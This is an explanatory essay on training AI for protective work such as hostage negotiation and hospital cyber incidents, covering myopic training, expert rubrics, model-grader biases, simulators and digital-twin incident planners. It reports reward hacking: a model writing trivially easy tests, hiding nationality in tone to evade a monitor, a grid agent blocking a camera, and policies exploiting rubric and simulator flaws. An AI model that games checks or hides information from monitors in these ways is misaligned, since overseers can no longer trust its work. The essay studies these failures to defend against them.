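r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the barricade example, the overseer might score each action at its expected value, 0.95 for "keep talking" and 0.80 for "send officers in". These scores stay the same whether or not the gun goes off in the fifth hour.

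Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the rewards for later steps influence earlier steps.

In one setting, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. The researchers first told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. The MONA-trained model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

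In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model did about as well as is possible without using nationality. However, the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in much the same way when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so this experiment provides little evidence about how good an overseer's approval has to be.

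The third setting tested that more directly. On a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole watched by a camera, but it could block the camera with one box and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, and a fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan a few steps further to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, it did the task without cheating over a range of planning lengths.

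The problem returned when the researchers let real consequences affect the approval. They had a frozen copy of the loan model finish each case and used its decision to score the rewritten application. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen copy through tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues allow the forecast to be elaborate, such as a prediction market or a research project, because training can wait for it. A panel could spend a week judging a choice that a negotiator made in ten seconds.

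The drawback is that a system trained this way doesn't learn plans whose merit its overseer cannot see. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring by foresight would probably have marked it down. This drawback matters most where the reward is reliable, as in Go, and less where a surprising plan may score well only because of a flaw in the reward. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems but recommended studying it for more capable ones.

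MONA also doesn't prevent single actions that only look good. A system can still earn approval by telling the overseer what he wants to hear, and if his forecasts are poor, it learns to make the same mistakes.

### Whose judgment the rubric carries

Forecasts and rubrics both depend on experts, so we need to know when experts are worth copying. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders use it well, agreed on two requirements for skilled intuition. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and nurses in intensive care for newborns often meet both requirements, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Experts'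 confidence is a poor guide to their skill, because people without skill can feel just as sure.

Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens "wicked" learning environments. His example is a hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who was admired for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. A police commander could be misled in a similar way if he sends officers in whenever he senses that a man is about to shoot. If the entry provokes shooting, his instinct seems to have been right, and he never learns whether the man would have surrendered.

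An expert can therefore deserve trust on one part of a case and not on another. The negotiator hears within seconds how a man reacts to a sentence, and she hears thousands of such reactions in a career, so her criteria for tone and timing probably reflect real effects. Her criteria for when to give up talking rest on far fewer cases, and in each she saw the result of only one of the two choices. Epidemic advisers have still fewer cases, so a developer would do better to rely on them for the questions to ask, such as whether people spread the infection before they feel ill, than for a ranking of school closures against train closures.

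ShadowBox, a method for training people, already grades decisions without waiting for results. Klein helped develop it from an idea by Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop they rank the possible actions, or the pieces of information they would attend to, and write down why. They then compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts, who don't need to be present. Klein and Borders (2016) evaluated the method with American soldiers and Marines and reported an improvement of about 28% in how well the trainees' rankings matched the experts'.

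That number, like a rubric score, measures agreement with the panel. It is good evidence that people can learn experts' priorities quickly from written cases, but it is not evidence that fewer people get hurt afterwards. The written reasons are the most useful part of ShadowBox for AI developers to copy. Two experts might both keep the laboratory online, one because she doubts the alarm and the other because patients need blood results. Their rankings would be identical, but their written reasons would show a disagreement that would matter in the next case.

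Many training rubrics do not come from experts. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that a model generated from sample answers. A model trained on those rubrics learns model-generated standards for good medical advice that were never corrected using patient outcomes.

### How model graders go wrong

Training needs far more scores than experts can supply, so model graders do most of the marking. They can apply written criteria reasonably well. Mahmoud and colleagues used three strong models as a reference, and these agreed with expert human graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another in comparable work. But model graders are sensitive to things that should make no difference. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores shift when someone reorders the scoring scale, relabels the scores or changes the reference answer.

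Language models used as judges also anchor on earlier scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score twenty fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from scores below 4. Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower with this prompt. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In follow-up tests, neither a warning to ignore the earlier score nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the effect. A developer who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore leave the first score out of the prompt.

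Letting the grader investigate does not solve this. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave graders tools to inspect the files, databases and programs that an AI agent had worked on. They then added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found it complete when it was incomplete, or the reverse. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the grader and the task. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion and then gave the note's verdict instead. Notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success in four of the five sets of tasks.

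A statement in an inquiry report that "the patient died" might influence a grader in the same way, but the experiment does not settle this, because the note was a false opinion and a death is a fact. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a fault closer to outcome bias among the known faults of model graders. It is called "fallacy oversight", and it means overlooking errors in the reasoning because the final answer is right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, regard it as a lack of ability rather than a bias, and outcome bias is not among the twelve biases they test.

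Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether knowing the result biases a model grader. Such a test would show the grader the same decision with a good result, with a bad result and with no result. It could take most of its design from Baron and Hershey's paired medical cases and would need few resources. Until someone runs it, hiding the result from the grader is safer, because people show this bias strongly and the models learned from human writing.

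Graders may also mistake good prose for good advice. Atkinson compared several systems that recommended either help or no action for 800 students at the Open University. He checked their recommendations against an "oracle", a hand-written rule that used each student's record and final result to determine what the adviser should have done. One system matched the oracle in 56% of cases on average and another in 65%, but a model grader gave the first a higher score, 0.818 to 0.743.

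This is weak evidence that graders reward bad advice. The grader ranked those two systems in the wrong order, but it gave its highest score to a system that matched the oracle at least 88% of the time. The published figures also conflict. In one table, GPT-4o agrees with the oracle on 90% of students on day 56 of the course, but in another it recommends action for 44 percentage points more students than the oracle did, which would limit agreement to 56%. The oracle also used the final result, so comparing advice with it relies on hindsight.

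### Learning to please the rubric

Even small grading errors become serious in training, because the policy produces many answers, the grader overrates some of them, and training makes those more common. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a model on medical and scientific questions and checking it regularly with three reference graders. At each check, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three reference graders rejected. With a weaker training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine. Both training graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

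A more accurate grader cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. Reference graders who compared medical answers using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy some safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer.

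This imbalance is a particular problem for protective work, where much of the skill is in not making things worse. An expert can easily list what a night team should check, but not every way the team could alarm the intruder or cut off a ward. A hospital adviser trained on such a rubric might recommend every sensible precaution at once, including several the team has no time for.

Developers can make the rubric harder to exploit by hiding part of it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raised the score every time. They measured progress with a second grader that cost twenty times as much and was not used in training. Without hidden criteria, the second grader's score for medical answers peaked at 31% and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. In science,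 the second grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without hidden criteria, and 16.4 points when half were hidden. Hiding criteria mainly slowed the decline and barely changed the peaks. A developer can get much of the same protection by tracking the second grader's score and stopping training when it peaks.

A second grader helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and took a majority vote over repeated judgments by the same model. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%, because it mostly repeated the same errors. Juries of different models also gained less than independent voters would have. Other remedies improve the grader or the rubric before training starts. Zhou and colleagues trained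 graders on examples that tempt them into known biases, which reduced those biases and largely preserved the graders' general ability. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before the policy can exploit them.

Human experts can still check a sample of decisions. They should see neither the model grader's score nor the result of the case, for the same reasons that apply to model graders. If they find no serious mistake in 59 decisions chosen at random, the developer can be 95% confident that the policy makes such mistakes less than 5% of the time on cases of that kind. The developer has to repeat the check as training changes the policy, and should add extra cases in which the policy has just begun to satisfy a criterion, since Mahmoud and colleagues found so much false credit there. Neither the rubric nor the spot check will expose an error that all the experts share,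 such as believing that a man who goes quiet must be calming down when he may be about to shoot.

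## What must a simulator get right for training in it to carry over?

A rubric is enough to grade a single decision by the hospital's night team, but training a system to handle the whole night requires a simulator, a program that takes an action as input and returns the resulting situation. The system learns to beat the simulated intruder, who may behave differently from a real one.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in reality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it as

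G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where π is the policy, ψ_s is its score in the simulator and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in the real world. A policy that stops 90% of simulated attacks and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 points. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish this from the differences between the two environments themselves. Nobody can build an exact copy of the world, they point out, and nobody needs one, because a policy can do equally well in both places if the differences don't affect it.

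### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

Liu and colleagues sort a simulator's errors into four kinds, one for each part of a reinforcement learning problem. An invented hospital simulator could have all four:

| Part | In the simulator | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the system sees | Every log entry arrives at once | Logs arrive late, and the intruder has deleted some |
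| Action: what it can do | "Disconnect the wing" works instantly | Somebody has to find the right switch |
| Transition: how the world responds | The intruder follows a script | The intruder notices and speeds up |
| Reward: what counts as success | Files saved | Files saved, minus the harm from late blood results |

Liu and colleagues apply the scheme, which comes from robotics and control, to language models that act through software tools. Their main example is an error in observation. Developers mostly test such models on requests in English, but users write in many languages. In a study they cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% on English requests to 28.5% on Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese that the tool could not accept.

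*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models for all four kinds of error. It used 199 tasks that each required a tool call and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or a published study. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusingly similar tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors such as time-outs by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

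These figures measure sensitivity to faults the researchers injected, not a real sim-to-real gap. The last category, which Zhou and colleagues call "reward", is also an odd fit, because a misleading label is something the model reads. The 40 points are therefore little evidence of what happens when a trainer rewards the wrong thing. The two studies together also show that an error's category doesn't determine how much damage it does. Typing errors and a change of language both affect observation, but only the change of language did much harm.

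### How small errors add up

Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, the basic result about inaccurate simulators, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). If a simulator's rewards and its probabilities for what happens next are close enough to the real ones, any given policy will earn nearly the same total reward in the simulator as in the real task. How close they must be depends on the number of steps in the task.

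Suppose that at each step the simulator assigns at most a share ε of the probability to the wrong next situations. For example, if an infected server has a 31% chance of infecting its neighbour in the next minute and the simulator gives it 30%, then ε is 0.01. For a task of T steps, with a correct check for success at the end,

|P_sim(success) − P_real(success)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

This form follows from the proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tightened the original result. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the simulator's forecast of the situation and the true forecast. The overlap is complete at the start, and each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of it. At least (1 − ε)^T is therefore left after T steps, so the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

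If a simulator has an error of 1% at each of 50 steps, a policy's success rate in reality can differ from its rate in the simulator by up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percentage points. The worst case occurs if every step carries a real 1% chance of a fatal slip that the simulator leaves out, so that it predicts certain success for a policy that actually succeeds about 60.5% of the time. The difference may be much smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel and people can repair many slips. The limit rises with the number of steps, from about 5 points for five steps to 87 points for a conversation of 200 exchanges with the barricaded man. Keeping it to 5 points over 50 steps requires an error of no more than about 0.1% per step.

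Lobel and Parr show that if a simulator's score for any policy is off by at most some limit, the policy that scores best in the simulator may fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice that limit. This is because the best policy's score can be too low and the chosen policy's score too high.

Kearns and Singh's learner builds its own simulator from experience. It treats a situation as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough. In their proof, the required number of tries grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the steps multiplies the tries by sixteen, other things being equal. This way of making a simulator accurate requires repetition, which a one-shot task rules out.

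### Ranking and realism

Fortunately, choosing well requires less than a close match. Suppose that two simulators estimate the chance that everyone survives the barricade:

| Action | True chance | Gloomy simulator | Close simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | 95% | 75% | 92% |
| Let the mother speak | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Send officers in | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The gloomy simulator is off by 20 points on every action but still ranks the right one first. The close simulator is never off by more than 3 points, yet it wrongly ranks putting the mother on the phone first. Training in each simulator would reinforce the action it ranks first, because the trainer compares each rollout with its group's average, and an error that affects all of them equally mostly cancels out.

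Accuracy still matters because it limits how bad a wrong choice can be. If a simulator's estimates are always within 3 points of the true success rates, the option it ranks highest can be at most 6 points worse than the best one, and here it is 5 points worse. Estimates that are too pessimistic, like the other simulator's, can also mislead people who compare them with figures from other sources. A commander who knows from past cases that sending officers in works 80% of the time, and who sees an estimate that talking works 75% of the time, will send them in, even if talking actually works more often.

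Roboticists have found both properties in real simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used a video generator as a simulator. A policy chose a movement, the generator produced what the robot's cameras would see next, and the policy responded. The team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction and compared the results with trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes the opposite error in two video simulators, which made tasks easier than they really were. One ranked the policies more accurately than the other, but the comparison used only three policies, each of which made five real attempts at each task.

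Researchers measure this with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies. For the three actions at the barricade, the gloomy simulator scores a perfect 0. The close simulator swaps two actions whose real success rates differ by 5 points, so it scores (5 + 5 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3 points.

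Correlation is the more familiar measure, but as *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, it does not directly show whether a simulator preserves the ranking. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one video simulator's success rates for eight robot policies had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference results, but the simulator put several policies in the wrong order and underrated the best three by 12 to 18 points. It would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing among the top policies. The reference was also a simulator, so the test shows only that the two measures can disagree.

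A realistic appearance matters even less. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video simulators with recordings of real robots, using 324,000 simulated segments chained into complete attempts. A simulator's accuracy in predicting real results depended mainly on how faithfully it followed the robot's actions over a long run, and less on how realistic the pictures looked. If the same holds for a hospital simulator, its logs can look crude as long as unplugging a server has the right consequences.

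### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate on average can still mislead a trainer, because training selects for plans that the simulator scores too highly, just as it selects for answers that a model grader scores too highly.

Suppose 100 plans would each work 70% of the time, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to work about 83% of the time. If the trainer searches 10,000 such plans, that figure rises to about 89%, although the selected plan is no better than the rest. A developer who checks the simulator on ordinary plans will therefore overestimate how accurate the simulator is on the plan that training selects.

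Reinforcement learning also reinforces behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. Suppose the scripted intruder in the hospital simulator always gives up after a server fails to answer twice. In a few rollouts, the policy will happen to unplug the server, reconnect it and unplug it again, and training will make that sequence more common. A real intruder would realize from it that somebody was watching. The policy would learn the wrong behavior even if the reward were exactly what the hospital wants, because the simulation is inaccurate.

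Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, and that using it afterwards can endanger people nearby. They say these errors could include wrong assumptions about human behaviour, a risk that matters for any simulator in which a language model plays the other party.

### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to fit the simulator to data. The developer records what the real system did after known actions, then adjusts the simulator's parameters until it produces the same results. Another version, called grounding, keeps the simulator as it is and learns a correction that makes its results realistic. Either way, the records cover only what people have already done. A hospital that has never disconnected a wing has no record of how long disconnecting one takes. The parameters also go out of date, for example when a robot's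 joints wear or a hospital replaces its software.

When developers don't know a quantity's exact value, they can use domain randomisation, which draws a new value from a wide range for each rollout. The real value is then likely to fall within the range the policy has practised on. Roboticists randomise friction, weight and lighting. A hospital simulator could randomise how fast the encryption spreads and how late the logs arrive.

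Zhou and colleagues tried this by training a small language model on about 4,000 disturbed examples instead of clean ones. The accuracy lost to misleading labels fell from 45 to 33 points, and the accuracy lost to runtime errors fell from 31.5 to 23.1, leaving about three quarters of each loss. The training included no runtime errors, but the model apparently handled them better because it gave up less often after a failed call.

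The experiment also found a smaller gain when training left out a type of disturbance. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%, while adding misleading labels to the training set raised it to 30.3%. The benefit for runtime errors depended on persistence being the right response, which the benchmark rewarded with full credit for trying again with the correct tool. But a hospital system that keeps retrying a blocked action might alert the intruder.

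Randomising a simulator's parameters does not change its structure. If the people in an epidemic simulator never travel, no infection rate will make them flee a city. A developer can guard against this by training a policy in several simulators built on different assumptions and rewarding it for its average or worst result across them. This works only if the simulators are wrong in different ways, and teams that read the same research tend to share assumptions.

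Developers can also penalise actions on which the simulators disagree:

score = average result − λ × disagreement

The developer sets λ higher for more caution. Suppose that three epidemic simulators rate school closures at 80, 78 and 76 out of 100, and stopping the trains at 95, 90 and 55. Stopping the trains has the higher average, 80 to 78. If disagreement is the highest rating minus the lowest and λ is 0.25, the penalty lowers school closures to 78 − 1 = 77 and stopping the trains to 80 − 10 = 70. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a stricter version, which ends a simulated rollout with a poor reward as soon as several learned models disagree too much. The penalty discourages a policy from exploiting a mistake in one simulator, but has no effect on mistakes they all share. It can also steer the policy away from a good action merely because nobody has studied it.

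### What made the remedies work in robotics

Most of these methods come from robotics, where researchers could always check the result on a robot. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers began by randomising over broad ranges that they set in advance. OpenAI's 2019 project to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand widened the ranges as the policy improved. That year, Chebotar and colleagues ran their policies on real robots during training and used the results to adjust the ranges.

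Robot trials are slow compared with software runs, but easier to collect than attempts at protective work. Ma and colleagues cite a robot project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts, or about two and a half minutes each. A police service that handles twenty barricade incidents a year would take 125 years to reach that number. A failed robot trial can also be repeated, since somebody can replace a dropped cup.

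Even a poor simulator is useful when real trials are available. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) shows that when a policy trained in simulation fails in the real world, the simulator may still be good enough to train it to explore. In the class of problems the paper analyses, this makes real-world learning exponentially more efficient than direct transfer or learning without a simulator. But the policy still has to explore in the real world, which nobody would allow at a barricade.

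### Checking a simulator against an event that has not happened

The validation circle is the problem that a simulator is most valuable where experience is missing, yet we need experience to justify trusting it. Suppose the health ministry has a simulator of the new infection and wants to know whether to believe its prediction about stopping the trains. The ministry could stop the trains and compare the result with the prediction, but by then it has already made the decision the simulator was supposed to inform. If it waits for enough similar epidemics to test the simulator properly, it could learn much of what it needs from those epidemics directly.

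Past data alone cannot show that a simulator is right. In one simulator, people might stay at home when they hear of the disease, and in another they might take the train to relatives in the country. Both could fit the forty cases of the first seven days perfectly and still give completely different forecasts for the next month. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this argument more generally about models of the earth in *Science* in 1994. They concluded that agreement with observations can support a model but never establish that it is true, because natural systems are open to influences that the model leaves out and different models can produce the same output.

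Two common substitutes for real trials also leave the simulator's accuracy unproven. Experts can judge whether a simulated epidemic looks plausible, but the simulator then reflects their beliefs, including the false ones. Developers can check one simulator against another, but then they have to justify trusting the second.

People can measure the ordinary parts of an unprecedented event beforehand, which is the best reply to the circularity argument. The hospital can time how long it takes to isolate a server on a quiet day and test whether a backup restores. The ministry can count train passengers. If such measurements kept the error to 0.1% per step, the simulation lemma would limit the total error to about 5 percentage points over 50 steps.

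That guarantee holds only if the simulator includes everything that affects each step, and connections between parts are easy to miss. In February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services mistyped a command and removed more servers than intended from its storage service. Two other subsystems relied on those servers and needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for years. The restart took longer than expected. Testing each subsystem separately might not have revealed that both depended on the same servers.

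A simulator gives stronger evidence that a plan fails than that it works. The hospital can trust a plan only if it works in whatever situation arises, and even a thousand successful simulated nights don't test a situation that nobody programmed. But one believable night on which the plan goes wrong is enough reason to reject or repair it. If a simulated team disconnects the wing and loses its own telephones, someone can check the result by tracing the real cables in the morning, so the conclusion no longer depends on the simulator.

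The Gemini Robotics Team used its video simulator this way, running its policies in generated scenes with ambiguous instructions and hazards such as knives or hot objects. The team found potentially unsafe behaviours and then reproduced examples on real robots. But the simulator also predicted too little success in ordinary tasks, so some of its failures would not happen on a real robot. A simulated failure is therefore a reason to investigate, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can check its cause. The hospital, for example, can check its cables. If a simulated man fires after hearing a certain sentence, the negotiator has a reason to reconsider that sentence, but she has no safe way to find out whether the real man would do the same.

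Training in a simulator also makes it less useful for finding failures. Each round removes failures that the simulator can reproduce, so a growing share of those that remain are ones it can't. A developer should therefore keep a second simulator, built by different people on different assumptions, only for testing. The second simulator also gradually becomes less useful if the developer keeps revising the policy until it passes.

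## How much of a cyber incident can be rehearsed?

Cyber defence suits simulation better than most protective work, because people can copy software exactly and run the copy. But the hospital can't copy the intruder or the doctors waiting for laboratory results, so some stages of the response are much easier to rehearse than others.

### The stages of a response

Responders first have to notice the attack and work out which machines and passwords the intruder has. They then stop it spreading, save the evidence, remove the intruder, fix the weakness that let the intruder in and restore the service. At some point they also have to tell regulators, patients and the public about the attack.

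| Stage | At the hospital | Can the team take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read the alarm and the logs | Yes, but an ignored alarm costs time |
| Assess | Scan other machines for the intruder | The team can stop scanning, but the intruder may have noticed |
| Contain | Unplug the server | The cable goes back in, but the intruder now knows |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the whole disk | Yes, since copying changes nothing |
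| Remove | Wipe the disk, reset stolen passwords | Wiping is final unless a copy exists |
| Restore | Rebuild from a backup and reconnect | The team can disconnect again, but a hidden intruder may already have spread |
| Notify | Tell the regulator and the press | No |

In incident response, the order of the steps matters as much as the steps themselves. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives an example plan for a server with ransomware. Responders disconnect the server, check whether other machines are contacting the attacker's address, and copy the disk bit by bit before wiping it. They then replace the outdated operating systems and restore the data from a backup. Wiping the disk before copying it could destroy the only trace of how the intruder got in, along with encrypted files that a key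 might later have unlocked.

### From network games to digital twins

The simplest practice environments are abstract games. In CAGE-2, a public challenge that researchers use as a benchmark, an intruder moves through a simulated company network while a defender tries to stop it. The game has only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. The player picks a move such as "defend this machine" without writing the commands that would carry it out.

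The advantage of a game is that a defender can be trained in it quickly. Hammar and colleagues trained one with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in 10 to 20 minutes per incident. But the training covered only that incident, so the defender had to be retrained for each new one.

An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers, which are isolated packages of software that can share one computer. Security staff call it a cyber range when they use it for practice. Commands can fail there for the same reasons as on a live network, such as a missing file or a blocked connection. Each attempt takes longer than a move in a game, and somebody has to restore the network to a saved state before the next attempt.

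A digital twin is a running copy of one particular system. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) suggest in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* that an organisation whose systems run in the cloud could build one by taking snapshots of the affected components and starting them in a private network. A twin of the hospital would include its unusual settings and little-known servers, provided that somebody knew they existed.

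### Filtering out invented actions

A language model can propose responses that no game designer thought of, but some of them sound right and achieve nothing. Hammar and colleagues built a planner to filter these out and presented it at NDSS, a network security conference, in 2026. The planner uses a fairly small language model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, without sending its logs to an outside company. The researchers trained the model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. They wrote 500 of these from attacks on their own test bed, and larger language models generated the rest in the same style.

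The planner describes the state of an incident with six yes-or-no questions: whether the team has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder, hardened the system and restored the service. At each step, the model proposes three actions and makes three forecasts for each. In each forecast, it predicts which answers the action would turn to "yes", then proposes a next action and predicts again until all six answers are "yes". The planner chooses the action whose forecasts have the fewest steps on average. An invented action changes no answers, so it adds a step to the forecast, and the planner should choose a useful action instead.

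Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it leaves the expected time to recovery unchanged. Given enough simulated runs and at least one useful candidate, they prove that the planner always avoids hallucinated actions if

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that a useful action saves, and η measures how far the model's predictions of the next state are from the truth. J is the longest expected recovery in reality, and J′ is the longest in the model's forecasts. If every useful action saves at least one step and neither J nor J′ is more than 13, then η must be below 1/(2 × 13 × 14), or 1/364, so the model can put at most about 0.14% of the probability on the wrong next states. This is nearly as strict as the 0.1% per step that the simulation lemma required for a 50-step task.

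The planner did not fully meet this condition. In theory, the chance of choosing an invented action should fall exponentially as the model proposes more candidates, but it fell roughly linearly. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of simulated runs. Another possible reason is that some incidents are harder than others, so when one candidate is useless, the rest tend to be too.

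A bigger concern for protective work is that the definition covers useless actions but not harmful ones. For example, wiping a server that holds the only copy of a patient's record removes the intruder, so one of the six answers changes to "yes" and the planner counts the step as progress.

On logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, the planner took an average of 13.46 steps to recover, counting unnecessary steps twice, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models. Without the look-ahead, the planner's average rose to 20.87, so the forecasts helped a good deal despite being imperfect. The planner failed to recover the system in 3.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 3.3%, too small a difference to show which is more reliable.

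The number of steps is a crude measure, since unplugging a cable counts the same as rebuilding a server. The researchers scored the plans by comparing them with reference answers, so the commands never had to work on a real machine. They left trials with working security teams for later. They recommend that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out.

### Testing each command in a twin

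Gao, Li and Hammar added a twin in which the proposed commands have to run. Their system first queries a language model ten times for the techniques the attacker probably used, and keeps those that appear in more than half of the answers. It tries these techniques on each connection in the twin to estimate how likely the attack is to spread along it. A planner then uses these estimates to simulate different orders of repair, and picks the one with the shortest wait for important machines.

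For the machine at the top of the list, the model proposes several actions and extends each one into a plan for full recovery. The system runs the commands in the twin and times them. If a command fails, the system rules out the action that led to it. It then carries out the fastest remaining action, uses the result to update its estimate of the intruder's position, and plans again.

The researchers ran three scripted attacks on the five-server test network. Over 50 runs, their system recovered the network about 90% of the time. Four of the largest language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%. The system's recovery commands also took 15.1% less time to run, not counting the time spent planning and checking them in the twin.

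Two other baselines, including Hammar's earlier planner, each recovered the network only 50% to 65% of the time. On written plans, Hammar's planner had failed in just 3% of cases. The attacks and the definitions of success were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a drop this large suggests that many plans that read well fail when a machine has to execute them.

In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) moved to a network of 33 components and also used the twin to check the diagnosis. The system replays the suspected attack in the twin and compares the traces it leaves, such as alerts and back doors, with those of the incident. If they differ, the model can revise its account once. This raised the average share of the attacker's actions that the model identified from 50% to 60% in the attack the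 researchers labelled "novice", and from 76% to 87% in the "experienced" attack. In the "expert" attack, the model found every action without this help.

The system then tests each candidate response from the same saved state of the twin. This gives it several attempts at one moment of one incident, which no response team ever gets. The baselines were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8:

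| Attack | Recovered, with twin | Recovered, best baseline | Planning time, with twin | Running the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 138 seconds |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 144 seconds |

Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can spread in minutes. A hospital that waited eighty minutes for a plan might therefore have little left to save. A system this slow could still help remove the intruder and rebuild the servers after the night team has contained the attack by hand.

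None of these researchers report a trial on a live incident. Both experiments with a twin also lacked a separate real network. A recovery counted as successful if it passed checks inside the same twin that had screened the commands, so the twin perfectly matched the network being recovered. A hospital's twin would not match its real network perfectly, and the recovery rate there would depend on what the twin left out.

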